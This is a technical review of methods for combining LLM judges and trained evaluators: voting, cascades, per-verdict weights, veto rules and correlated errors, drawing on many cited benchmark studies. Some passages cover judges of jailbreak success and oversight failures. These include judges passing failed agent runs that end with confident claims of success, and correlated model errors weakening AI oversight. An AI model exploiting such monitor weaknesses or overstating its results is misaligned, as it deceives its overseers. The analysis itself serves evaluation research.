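Adding judges has diminishing returns even if all of them are equally good. If the errors of K judges each have standard deviation s and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the variance of their average error is s²(1 + (K − 1)r)/K, which never falls below r·s². *SLMJury* tested every three-judge panel drawn from its five best judges. The best panel's majority vote was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone, and most panels did worse than that judge or barely matched it.

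Evidence on combining weak judges is mixed. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested LLM judges on debate speeches, combining three weak judges improved agreement with humans by about five points, while combining strong ones had no effect. In *STRIVE* (2026), a majority vote of weak judges scored 33% on a hard set of items, while the best of them scored 47% alone.

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* that combining a good scoring method with worse ones by majority vote can reduce accuracy. They used 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to pick the best of four replies in RewardBench 2. Each model used three ordinary methods: grading replies separately, choosing from the full list, and comparing pairs. In a fourth method, the model read only the reply and guessed the instruction behind it, and the reply was scored by how much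 the guess overlapped with the real instruction. This fourth method was right 34.5% of the time on average, while a majority vote over all four was right only 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from picking at random.

The three ordinary methods averaged 17% to 21% accuracy, partly because ties and unreadable outputs counted as wrong. With equal votes, they could overrule the one method that worked. Wang and colleagues concluded that voting "injects noise" and suggested learned or confidence-based weights. The result is stronger evidence against giving equal votes to judges of very unequal accuracy than against combining a competent evaluator with a competent LLM. A team can avoid the problem by measuring each judge's accuracy separately and leaving out any that do no better than chance.

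*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) also used RewardBench 2, but its results are harder to dismiss because its judges were competent. The judges, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, graded each reply from 1 to 10. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Much of the gain came from breaking ties, which counted as wrong and fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions. A trained evaluator's finer scores might break ties more cheaply, but the study didn't test one.

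The researchers then blended the two models' average scores, with weights that depended on how much the small model's eight scores for a reply varied. The blend reached 83.2% on the data used to tune it, above the 81.5% that GPT-5.4 achieved alone on the full set, but this apparent gain disappeared on held-out questions, where the blend scored 80.2%. With only about 340 held-out questions, the interval around that score extends about four points either way, so the blend may not be worse than GPT-5.4.

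Combining more techniques didn't help either. Averaging eight GPT-5.4 scores and adding one sentence of task-specific criteria to the prompt gave 83.6% at 5.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score per reply. Adding a sample graded reply to the prompt and including the small model's scores gave 82.6% at 6.8 times the cost. Lail and Markham got their best result, 85.8%, by averaging eight scores from a different small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same criteria and no second judge. This cost only 1.3 times as much as the single GPT-5.4 score. On this benchmark, choosing a better judge helped more than any blend they tried.

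## Trusting each judge more on one kind of verdict

Most of the weights in the previous section apply equally to a judge's "yes" and its "no". That wastes information when one judge is better on positives and the other on negatives, as with the example judges. The trained evaluator catches 90% of positives, compared with 70% for the LLM judge, but it correctly clears only 80% of negatives, compared with 95%. One view is that a fusion rule should rely on each judge where it is strong.

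A developer can't use one judge for the positive items and the other for the negative ones, because nobody knows which items are which when the verdicts arrive, so the rule must rely on the verdicts alone. The practical options are to require a "yes" from both judges, to accept a "yes" from either, or to let a minority of judges veto the rest.

### Why a judge may do better on one class

One cause is the balance of classes in the training data. A classifier trained mostly on positives needs less evidence to call an item positive, so at a threshold of 0.50 it catches most positives but raises many false alarms. Suppose 80% of the training items were positive, but only 20% of the items it now grades are. A score of 0.80 then means the classifier found no evidence either way, and the item has a 20% chance of being positive.

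An evaluator's two rates also depend on its threshold. If it gives too many false alarms, raising the threshold may be simpler than adding a second judge.

Many LLM judges are lenient. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models whether agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing had completed their tasks. The test had 1,019 recorded runs, 57% of them failures. Of the 27 models, 23 were more accurate on successful runs than on failed ones. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, accepted 99.8% of the successful runs but rejected only 46.3% of the failed ones.

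The judges relied heavily on the agent's written account of its actions. Removing that text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success can therefore easily pass. The small judges in *SLMJury* also tended to be too lenient when marking answers. For the best three, 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

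Rubrics can push an LLM judge in the opposite direction. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the LLM judges that MagicSchool, a maker of AI tools for schools, uses to look for failures in its products. A second LLM re-examined 140,000 failures that these judges had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them. The team traced many of the false alarms to rubrics written as bulleted checklists, which let a judge fail a reply for any single item.

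Human raters may also follow conventions that aren't in the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this may be why Jev and all three low-priced LLM judges gave lower grades than humans on six of seven sets of graded criteria. Since both kinds of judge were too strict, combining them wouldn't have corrected the bias.

Some apparent differences come from the labels. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the judges looked for any factual error in an answer, but the labels recorded only whether the answer repeated one planted false claim. Human reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms. In 22, the judge had found a real error other than the planted one. Two came from mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear.

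A judge's high accuracy on one class means little unless its accuracy on the other class is also known. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter LLM judge that flagged 99% of faulty agent runs but also flagged every fault-free run.

### From verdicts to probabilities

A fusion rule should use each verdict's predictive value, which is how often that verdict is right. At 20% prevalence, the example LLM judge's "yes" is right 78% of the time, against 53% for the evaluator, even though the evaluator finds more of the positives. The evaluator's "no" is right 97% of the time, against 93% for the LLM judge, even though the LLM judge clears more of the negatives. The LLM judge raises fewer false alarms, which makes its "yes" more reliable, and the evaluator misses fewer positives, which makes its "no" more reliable.

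This suggests trusting the evaluator's "no" and the LLM judge's "yes", but that doesn't settle any disagreement between them. Both verdicts are trusted when the evaluator gives a "no" and the LLM judge a "yes", and neither is when the evaluator gives a "yes" and the LLM judge a "no". The rule therefore has to depend on the combination of the two verdicts.

If the judges' errors are independent within each class, both judges give a "yes" to 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of positives and to 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of negatives. Among 1,000 items with 200 positives, that is 126 positives and 8 negatives, so an item with two "yes" verdicts is positive with probability 126/134, or 94.0%. The probabilities for the other combinations are calculated the same way.

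| Evaluator | LLM judge | Positives (of 200) | Negatives (of 800) | Probability of a positive | The same at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 126 | 8 | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| yes | no | 54 | 152 | 26.2% | 58.7% |
| no | yes | 14 | 32 | 30.4% | 63.6% |
| no | no | 6 | 608 | 1.0% | 3.8% |

The most accurate rule picks the more likely class for each combination of verdicts. At 20% prevalence, a positive is more likely than not only when both judges answer "yes", so the rule requires both. At 50% prevalence, one "yes" from either judge is enough.

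| Rule | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy at 20% prevalence | Accuracy at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 90% | 80% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| LLM judge alone | 70% | 95% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| "Yes" only if both give it | 63% | 99% | 91.8% | 81.0% |
| "Yes" if either gives it | 97% | 76% | 80.2% | 86.5% |

The best rule beats the better judge by 1.8 points at 20% prevalence and by 1.5 points at 50%. The rule that is best at one prevalence is the worst of the four at the other, even though the judges are the same. When 36% to 41% of items are positive, using the LLM judge alone is best. A rule that knew each item's class and used the stronger judge for that class would score 94.0% at 20% prevalence, but no such rule is available.

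#### A weight for each verdict

The same calculation gives each verdict its own weight. A verdict's likelihood ratio is how many times more common that verdict is among positives than among negatives.

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 | 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 |
| LLM judge | 0.70/0.05 = 14 | 0.30/0.95 = 0.32 |

Multiplying the odds of a positive by the ratio for each verdict gives the new odds. At 20% prevalence, where the odds start at 0.25, the evaluator can overrule the LLM judge's "yes" but not its "no". A "yes" from the LLM judge raises the odds to 3.5, and a "no" from the evaluator then lowers them to 0.44, so the result is "no". A "no" from the LLM judge lowers the odds to 0.08, and a "yes" from the evaluator then raises them only to 0.36, so the result is still "no".

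If the trained evaluator returns a calibrated score, the rule can set a different threshold for each LLM verdict. In this example, the LLM judge's "yes" should stand unless the evaluator's score is below 0.07, and its "no" should stand unless the score is above 0.76. A score near 0 can then overrule a "yes", and a score near 1 can overrule a "no", which the both-must-agree rule doesn't allow.

### When one error costs more than the other

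Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, and p is the probability of a positive, the expected cost of answering "no" is pm and the expected cost of answering "yes" is (1 − p)f. The result should therefore be "yes" when

p > f / (f + m).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is three times as bad, the cut-off falls to 25%, and a single "yes" is enough even at 20% prevalence. The table gives the best rule for the example judges at that prevalence.

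| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | Always "no" |
| 0.06 to 2.3 | "Yes" only if both give it |
| 2.3 to 2.8 | LLM judge alone |
| 2.8 to 101 | "Yes" if either gives it |
| Above 101 | Always "yes" |

A team that screens replies for harm might consider one miss as bad as ten false alarms. On the 1,000 items, the either-suffices rule has 6 misses and 192 false alarms, which is as bad as 252 false alarms. The both-must-agree rule has 74 misses and 8 false alarms, which is as bad as 748, although it is almost 12 percentage points more accurate.

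### What shared errors do to the rule

The figures above assume that the judges' errors are independent, which is false when the same items are hard for both. The size of the effect depends on which errors they share. The table changes only the overlap between their errors and keeps each judge's two rates fixed.

| Overlap of errors | Both must agree, 20% prevalence | Either suffices, 50% prevalence |
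|---|---|---|
| Independent within each class | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| As many shared misses and shared false alarms as possible | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| As many shared false alarms as possible, no shared misses | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| As many shared misses as possible, no shared false alarms | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| Better judge alone | 90.0% | 85.0% |

If the judges' errors overlap as much as possible in both classes, combining the judges gains nothing over using the better one. The effect of overlap in just one class depends on the rule. When both judges must agree, a miss by either loses the positive, so it is better for them to miss the same items. A false alarm gets through only if both judges raise it, so shared false alarms make this rule less accurate. Under the either-suffices rule, shared misses are the harmful kind of overlap.

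This matters most when a team adopts a rule to correct a bias that both judges have. If both are lenient towards harmful replies, they will probably miss many of the same ones, so accepting a flag from either will help less than it would if their errors were independent. Errors can overlap heavily among LLM judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent.

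### The minority veto in *Beyond Consensus*

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) looked for a voting rule for judges that nearly all lean the same way. They had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Valid feedback, the positive class, made up about 92% of the labelled items.

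Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a tendency the researchers call "agreeableness bias". The bias didn't show in overall accuracy because so little of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%.

Jain and colleagues used the judges to estimate the share of each model's feedback that is valid, to help developers choose between models. They therefore scored each method by its largest error across the six labelled models. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote, which accepted feedback with at least 8 "valid" votes out of 14, was off by up to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable and so couldn't count towards the eight. Repairing the formatting reduced that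 share to 3.5% and the vote's largest error to 4.8 points.

Jain and colleagues' alternative, the *minority veto*, rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. Its largest error was 2.8 points after the repairs, and missing verdicts hardly affected it because they don't count as objections. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, against 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so a team adopting the veto needs human labels too.

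The veto is much better at estimating averages than at sorting individual items. Its two rates imply that, on the labelled feedback, it wrongly rejects about 250 valid items and wrongly accepts about 310 invalid ones, and these errors nearly cancel in the average. But only about 36% of the items it rejects are invalid, and about 91% of its verdicts are correct, slightly fewer than if it accepted everything.

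A stricter veto that rejects feedback after a single objection would still let through more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges accepted it. It would also reject much of the valid feedback, because all 14 judges accepted only 58% of it.

#### Correcting for the judges' error rates

Jain and colleagues got better estimates by modelling the errors directly. For every pairing of judge and model, they applied the earlier formula for the share of positives that a judge reports. Fourteen judges and 14 models give 196 reported shares and 42 unknowns, which are the true share of valid feedback for each model and two error rates for each judge. They searched numerically for the values that best reproduce the 196 shares while staying close to the estimates from the human labels. They put the most weight on matching the true negative rates, which were the main source of error.

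Without the labels, the method's estimates were off by up to 15.8 points, worse than a majority vote. With one labelled model, it matched the best veto, and with five its error was 1.2 points. The paper presents this as a twofold improvement on the veto's 2.8 points, but 2.8 is the veto's largest error among six models, while 1.2 is an average over single-model tests, since calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves one for testing. Still, with four or more labelled models, even the least favourable choice of calibration data gave a smaller maximum error than the best vote.

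This correction estimates only the average quality of a model's feedback, so it can't be used to decide which comments a student should see. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may vary with the difficulty of the problem or the model that wrote the feedback. If a new model's mistakes are subtler, the judges will miss more of them and the corrected estimate will be too high.

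All 14 judges were prompted LLMs, so the study doesn't show what a trained evaluator would add. With only two judges, letting either one veto feedback means both must approve it. A trained evaluator could help most if it rejected the invalid feedback that the LLMs all accept, but nobody tested this.

### Requiring every run to agree

When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, which makes it more attractive to require agreement before flagging a reply. MagicSchool's judges had this problem. Rohlfs and colleagues now run most of them three to five times on a suspect reply, with the same LLM and rubric, and flag the reply only if it fails every run. They stop as soon as it passes one, so most replies need little more than one call.

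The team also chose a different LLM for some of the judges and made the rubrics more lenient, for example by telling a judge to pass a reply if the violation is a matter of opinion. On 2,482 synthetic cases, the number of flags from 21 judges fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judges still caught all 570 items in a separate set of deliberately severe failures.

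It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from requiring agreement. Five of the 21 judges use only one run. Requiring agreement can only remove flags, so the increase in real failures flagged, from 24 to 43, must come from the new LLMs and rubrics. The severe cases also provide little evidence about subtle failures, which a stricter rule is most likely to miss.

*trajectory-judge* used the opposite rule. It applied one LLM judge three times to each agent run and flagged the run if the judge found a fault at least once. This caught more of one type of fault, but if 5% of runs were faulty, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 82% to 70%.

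Both studies ran a single LLM judge several times, which mainly removes random variation. A trained evaluator could replace one of those runs and costs almost nothing to run. Its errors might also overlap less with the LLM's than those of another LLM run would. Whether it helps depends on how the two kinds of judge compare on each class.

### Trained evaluators and LLM judges compared by class

#### HaluEval

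The rates from Li and colleagues show that Jev does worse than GPT-6 on HaluEval only on answers that aren't hallucinated. Jev caught about eight more of the 1,500 hallucinated answers, too few to count as a strength. GPT-6 is therefore about as good as Jev on hallucinated answers and better on the others, whereas dividing trust between the judges requires each to be better on one kind of answer.

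Half of these answers are hallucinated. At that rate, a "no" from either judge is right 83% of the time, while a "yes", meaning the answer is hallucinated, is right 93% of the time from Jev and 96% from GPT-6. The gap between the two judges on "yes" verdicts would be much wider in ordinary use, where hallucinations are rarer. If one answer in 20 were hallucinated, a "yes" would be right 43% of the time from Jev and 59% from GPT-6.

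The two judges' errors are far from independent. If they were, flagging an answer when either judge objects would be about 94% accurate on this benchmark, five points better than GPT-6 alone. On the 240 answers that Li and colleagues reviewed, Jev contradicted the label on 30 and GPT-6 on 32, including 26 that both contradicted. Most of those 26 labels turned out to be wrong, so the class rates partly measure mistakes in HaluEval.

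#### Jailbreak evaluation

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce harmful content that it should refuse. Researchers use automatic judges to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and several studies have compared trained evaluators with prompted LLMs as judges. Here, the positive class is a successful jailbreak.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, labelled by three experts, and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 100 responses labelled by three computer science students. The most recent comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), covers six judges. The table shows its results on JailbreakQR, a set of 400 labelled responses, with rates calculated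 from Mu's reported accuracy, F1 scores and false positive rate.

| Study | Judge | Kind | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | Trained | 87% | 73% |
| | Llama Guard | Trained | 39% | 91% |
| | Llama Guard 2 | Trained | 89% | 87% |
| | GPT-4 | Prompted | 91% | 90% |
| | Llama 3 70B | Prompted | 95% | 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | Trained | 53% | 93% |
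| | Llama Guard | Trained | 70% | 89% |
| | GPT-4 | Prompted | 93% | 90% |
| Mu | HarmBench classifier | Trained | 86% | 91% |
| | StrongReject | Prompted | 88% | 92% |
| | JADES | Prompted | 90% | 94% |

The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, had a different pattern of errors in each of the three studies. It raised many false alarms in Chao and colleagues' study, missed almost half the jailbreaks in Chen and colleagues', and made a nearly even balance of the two errors in Mu's. Differences between the test sets probably explain much of this variation. Chao and colleagues deliberately included harmless examples that look harmful, and Mu counted partly successful jailbreaks as positives. GPT-4's error rates barely differed between the two 2024 studies.

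The results from Chen and colleagues call for caution because the sample is small and the reported figures are inconsistent. They report 88% agreement with the human labels for the HarmBench classifier and 78% for GPT-4, but GPT-4's error rates of 10% and 7% imply agreement of at least 90%. The other judges' results imply that about 42% of the responses were jailbreaks. At that rate, agreement should be about 76% for the HarmBench classifier and 91% for GPT-4. The researchers chose the HarmBench classifier for their main experiment partly because of its reported accuracy.

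Mu ran all the prompted judges on the same LLM, so differences between their results show how much the prompting method matters. The LLM was a version of Qwen3.8 27B without safety training, chosen to prevent refusals. JADES breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. On 330 responses that weren't refusals, it caught 92% of the successful jailbreaks and cleared 96% of the rest. JailbreakBench's prompt, which asks for a single overall verdict, caught 75% and cleared 88%. The HarmBench classifier and StrongReject, which scores a response against a rubric, were within about two points of each other on JailbreakQR, both on successful jailbreaks and on the rest.

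Error rates also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked an automated system of three evaluators against 600 human-labelled responses. The system wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It missed 33% of the successful attempts in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity.

#### No general direction

These studies don't support a general rule that trained evaluators are better on one kind of verdict and LLM judges on the other. LLM judges were too lenient with computer-using agents and code feedback, but too strict at MagicSchool. LLM judges can also err in opposite directions on the same task. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgments about human rights violations, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed real violations more often than they flagged false ones, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's misses outnumbered its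 false alarms by as much as 20 to 1. Its safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the violations.

Among trained evaluators, the original Llama Guard missed many jailbreaks in both 2024 studies, while the HarmBench classifier leaned toward opposite kinds of error in the two. Training can also produce a judge that is about equally accurate on successes and failures. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-35B on both successful and failed runs, then trained it further on failures that look like successes. It accepted 85.0% of the successful runs and rejected 86.2% of the failed ones. It is only loosely a trained evaluator, however, because it writes out its reasoning.

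A team that takes error rates from another study can therefore choose the wrong rule. Suppose it pairs the HarmBench classifier with GPT-4, and 37% of the responses are jailbreaks, as in the set that Chao and colleagues used. If the judges' errors are independent and GPT-4 gives a "yes" while the classifier gives a "no", the probability of a jailbreak is 48% with the rates from Chao and colleagues and 73% with those from Chen and colleagues. A probability of 48% favours flagging a response only if both judges do, while 73% favours using GPT-4 alone.

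## Whether the two judges make different mistakes

All of these rules work better when the two judges make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, in rubric grading, trained evaluators and LLM judges mostly fail on the same items, even though their different designs suggest they might not.

### Five judges on nine panels

The researchers compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges from their vendors' cheaper tiers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded the same 5,003 items, each pairing an output with one criterion. The items came from seven public benchmarks with human labels, and the researchers arranged them into nine panels. Two panels use yes/no questions, about students' chemistry answers (RiceChem) and chatbots' replies on health (HealthBench). The other seven mostly use scales of three to five levels.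 They cover essays by learners of English (ELLIPSE), single turns and whole dialogues (FED), assistant replies (HelpSteer2), long answers by Reddit users and ChatGPT (LFQA), and dialogue replies from two collections, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat (USR).

Every judge read the same wording of each criterion, with no worked examples. In the main runs, the LLM judges graded one criterion at a time. The researchers also tried having them grade a whole rubric at once, using high reasoning effort, and using a higher-priced model from each vendor (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro). None of these changed the main conclusions.

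The table shows how often each judge exactly matched the human label in the main runs. For panels with several raters, the last column shows how often one human rater matched the rounded average of the others.

| Panel | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
| HealthBench | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
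| ELLIPSE | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| FED, turns | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| FED, dialogues | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
| LFQA | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| USR, PersonaChat | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

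Each decision model was compared with three LLM judges on nine panels, giving 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate than the LLM judge in four comparisons, three of them on the yes/no panels, and significantly less accurate in four, all on panels with scales. In eight others the difference was reliably within five points, and the remaining 11 were inconclusive. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight comparisons and significantly less accurate in five.

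Jev graded everything for about six cents, and the Decider cost slightly less. Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times. Jev took 29 seconds, while the fastest LLM judge took 14 minutes.

Two panels are weak tests of judging skill. On HelpSteer2, always giving each criterion's most common level would match 60.0% of the labels, more than Jev or any of the LLM judges matched. The Decider beat that figure, but its training data include HelpSteer2's labels. On LFQA, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matches 68.1% of the labels.

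### Counting repeated errors

To measure overlap, Rao and Callison-Burch took the items that a decision model got wrong and counted how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer. Some matches would occur even if the judges erred independently, because two strict judges will often choose the same low grade. The researchers therefore estimated how many matches to expect, based on how each LLM judge graded other items with the same label. Suppose Jev gives an essay a 2 for grammar when the label is 3. If Luna gives a 2 to half of the other essays labelled 3 for grammar, the expected chance that it repeats Jev's error is 50%.

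They applied this measure to Jev's 12 most confident errors on each scale panel, 84 in total. Of the 252 LLM verdicts on these errors, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the LLM judges repeated its answer 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%. The higher-priced LLM judges did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

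The 96% covers only the extreme cases. Of all Jev's errors, the LLM judges repeated 58% to 68% on each scale panel. This was 19 to 34 percentage points more than expected on six of the panels and 9 points more on ELLIPSE, where shared strictness explains most of the repetition.

The measure can also miss some shared failures. On ELLIPSE, the LLM judges gave 36 verdicts on items the Decider had confidently got wrong. Only 16 matched the Decider's answer, slightly fewer than expected. But all 36 were wrong in the same direction as the Decider's, and the other 20 were even further from the human label.

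### What cascades and juries gained

Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades, with a decision model as the first judge and an LLM as the fallback. They compared each cascade with the best single judge on its panel, which could be one of the LLMs or the decision model.

With the cheaper LLMs as fallbacks, no Jev cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, and no Decider cascade by more than 1.7, under any of the study's settings, even with oracle thresholds. For a fairer estimate, the researchers chose the threshold, the fallback and the best single judge on half of each panel and scored the cascade on the other half, averaging over 50 random splits. By this estimate, Jev's largest gain in the main runs was 1.5 points, on HealthBench, and its cascades scored below the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

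Stronger fallbacks did little to change this. One Jev cascade on HelpSteer2 beat the best judge in the higher-priced group by 3.7 points, but that group did poorly on the panel. No cascade with a higher-priced fallback gained more than 1.7 points over the best judge across both price levels.

The gains were small because the cascades kept few items that only Jev got right. The best Jev cascade on each scale panel kept at most 14 of these. On HealthBench there were 18, compared with 10 kept items that only Gemini got right. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

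The Decider's cascades had a different problem. The Decider alone was already the best judge on most panels. On ELLIPSE, its cascade was 17.4 points more accurate than the fallback, Gemini, but the Decider alone did better still when the researchers asked it for a position on the scale instead of a choice between labels. The same change helped Jev alone reach 70.7% on the FED turns, more than any Jev cascade, at about 1/650 of Gemini's cost.

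The researchers also tried a jury, taking the median of the three LLM judges' grades, or the majority verdict on yes/no questions. In the main runs, the jury never beat the most accurate single judge among Jev and the three LLMs, and on ELLIPSE it trailed that judge by 12.8 points. With Jev added, the jury beat the most accurate single judge by at most 1.0 point (interval −2.3 to +4.3). No jury that included either decision model was significantly more accurate than its best member under any setting. On 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors, the median of the three LLM judges matched Jev's wrong answer.

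### The overlap between Jev and GPT-6

Li and colleagues say that Jev and GPT-6 make mistakes on different items, which seems to contradict these results. Their main evidence is the JudgeBench result described earlier, in which GPT-6 is right on 60 of the 75 items that Jev gets wrong, and Jev is right on 9 of the 24 that GPT-6 gets wrong.

Even on these 350 pairs, the two judges share 15 errors, compared with about five if their errors were independent. Only the nine pairs that Jev alone gets right can raise accuracy above GPT-6's. Human reviewers sided with Jev on one of those nine and with GPT-6 on another, and reached no decision on the other seven. The real gain available over GPT-6 is therefore between one and eight pairs, or 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

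The counts in both papers allow a direct comparison. In the table, Jev's partner is GPT-6 in the first two rows and, in the other rows, the LLM judge from Rao and Callison-Burch's best Jev cascade. A perfect chooser picks a correct judge whenever at least one of the two is correct.

| Items | Partner | Jev's errors that the partner corrects | Partner's errors that Jev corrects | Better judge alone | Perfect chooser |
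|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | GPT-6 | 60 of 75 (80%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| RewardBench | GPT-6 | 54 of about 106 (51%) | 60 of about 112 (54%) | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| HealthBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 of 92 (46%) | 33 of 83 (40%) | 79.6% | 87.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48 of 181 (27%) | 28 of 161 (17%) | 54.3% | 62.2% |
| LFQA | Luna | 27 of 112 (24%) | 17 of 102 (17%) | 71.5% | 76.3% |
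| ELLIPSE | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 284 of 1,340 (21%) | 30 of 1,086 (3%) | 29.8% | 31.8% |

GPT-6 corrects a much larger share of Jev's errors than the cheaper LLMs do on rubric scales. But a rule that always chose the more accurate judge on each item would gain more over the better single judge on HealthBench and HelpSteer2 (about eight points) than on JudgeBench (2.6 points). The judges in the rubric study therefore do make some different mistakes, but the cascades failed to find most of them. Part of the eight-point gain may be luck, because two judges that are both guessing between adjacent levels will sometimes be right on different items, and no rule can predict which.

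A cascade can gain accuracy even when the two judges' errors overlap heavily. The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench but not on JudgeBench, even though the judges' errors are more correlated on RewardBench (about 0.44 versus 0.27). On RewardBench, the errors the judges don't share are split almost evenly between them, so each judge is right on some items the other gets wrong, whereas on JudgeBench nearly all the unshared errors are Jev's.

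### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies differ most obviously in the strength of the fallback, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat Jev by nine points on JudgeBench, yet it was one of the three higher-priced models that together repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors on rubrics. But Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test a flagship model such as GPT-6, so a stronger fallback might still correct more of those errors.

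The task probably matters more. A judge can work out which JudgeBench answer is correct, and a model that reasons well will often succeed where Jev fails. Of the disputed pairs that test reasoning, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 27 and with Jev on none. But reasoning can't reveal whether raters would give an essay's grammar a 2 or a 3 if the rubric doesn't make this clear. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised the LLM judges' reasoning effort, the judges still repeated about 97% of Jev's confident errors.

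Wrong labels can also create apparent shared errors, since two correct judges will both contradict a wrong label. Wrong labels explain 24 of the 26 errors that Jev and GPT-6 shared in the reviewed HaluEval answers.

The two studies' data look more alike when Jev is most confident. Across RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, Jev gave 2,332 verdicts with a probability of 1, and about 50 of them contradicted the label. GPT-6 differed from Jev in correctness on only two of these verdicts, so it repeated nearly all of the errors. About 86% of Jev's errors at a confidence of 0.90 or above came from HaluEval, so many of the shared errors are probably mistakes in the labels.

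Finally, the studies use different baselines. Li and colleagues mainly compare their cascade with GPT-6, while Rao and Callison-Burch compare theirs with the best single judge. On the 4,850 items from the three benchmarks, GPT-6 scores 90.0%, the cheaper GPT-5.6 scores 91.1%, and a cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 with a threshold of 0.90 scores 91.2%. Even with this oracle threshold, the cascade is only 0.1 points better than GPT-5.6 alone, though it is 1.2 points better than GPT-6. It costs about a third as much as GPT-5.6. When the same baseline is used, both studies support using a cascade to save money, but neither offers much evidence that it makes judging more accurate.

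### Correlated errors among language models

Language models in general often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A stronger fallback model makes fewer errors, but its errors may be more likely to match those of another strong judge.

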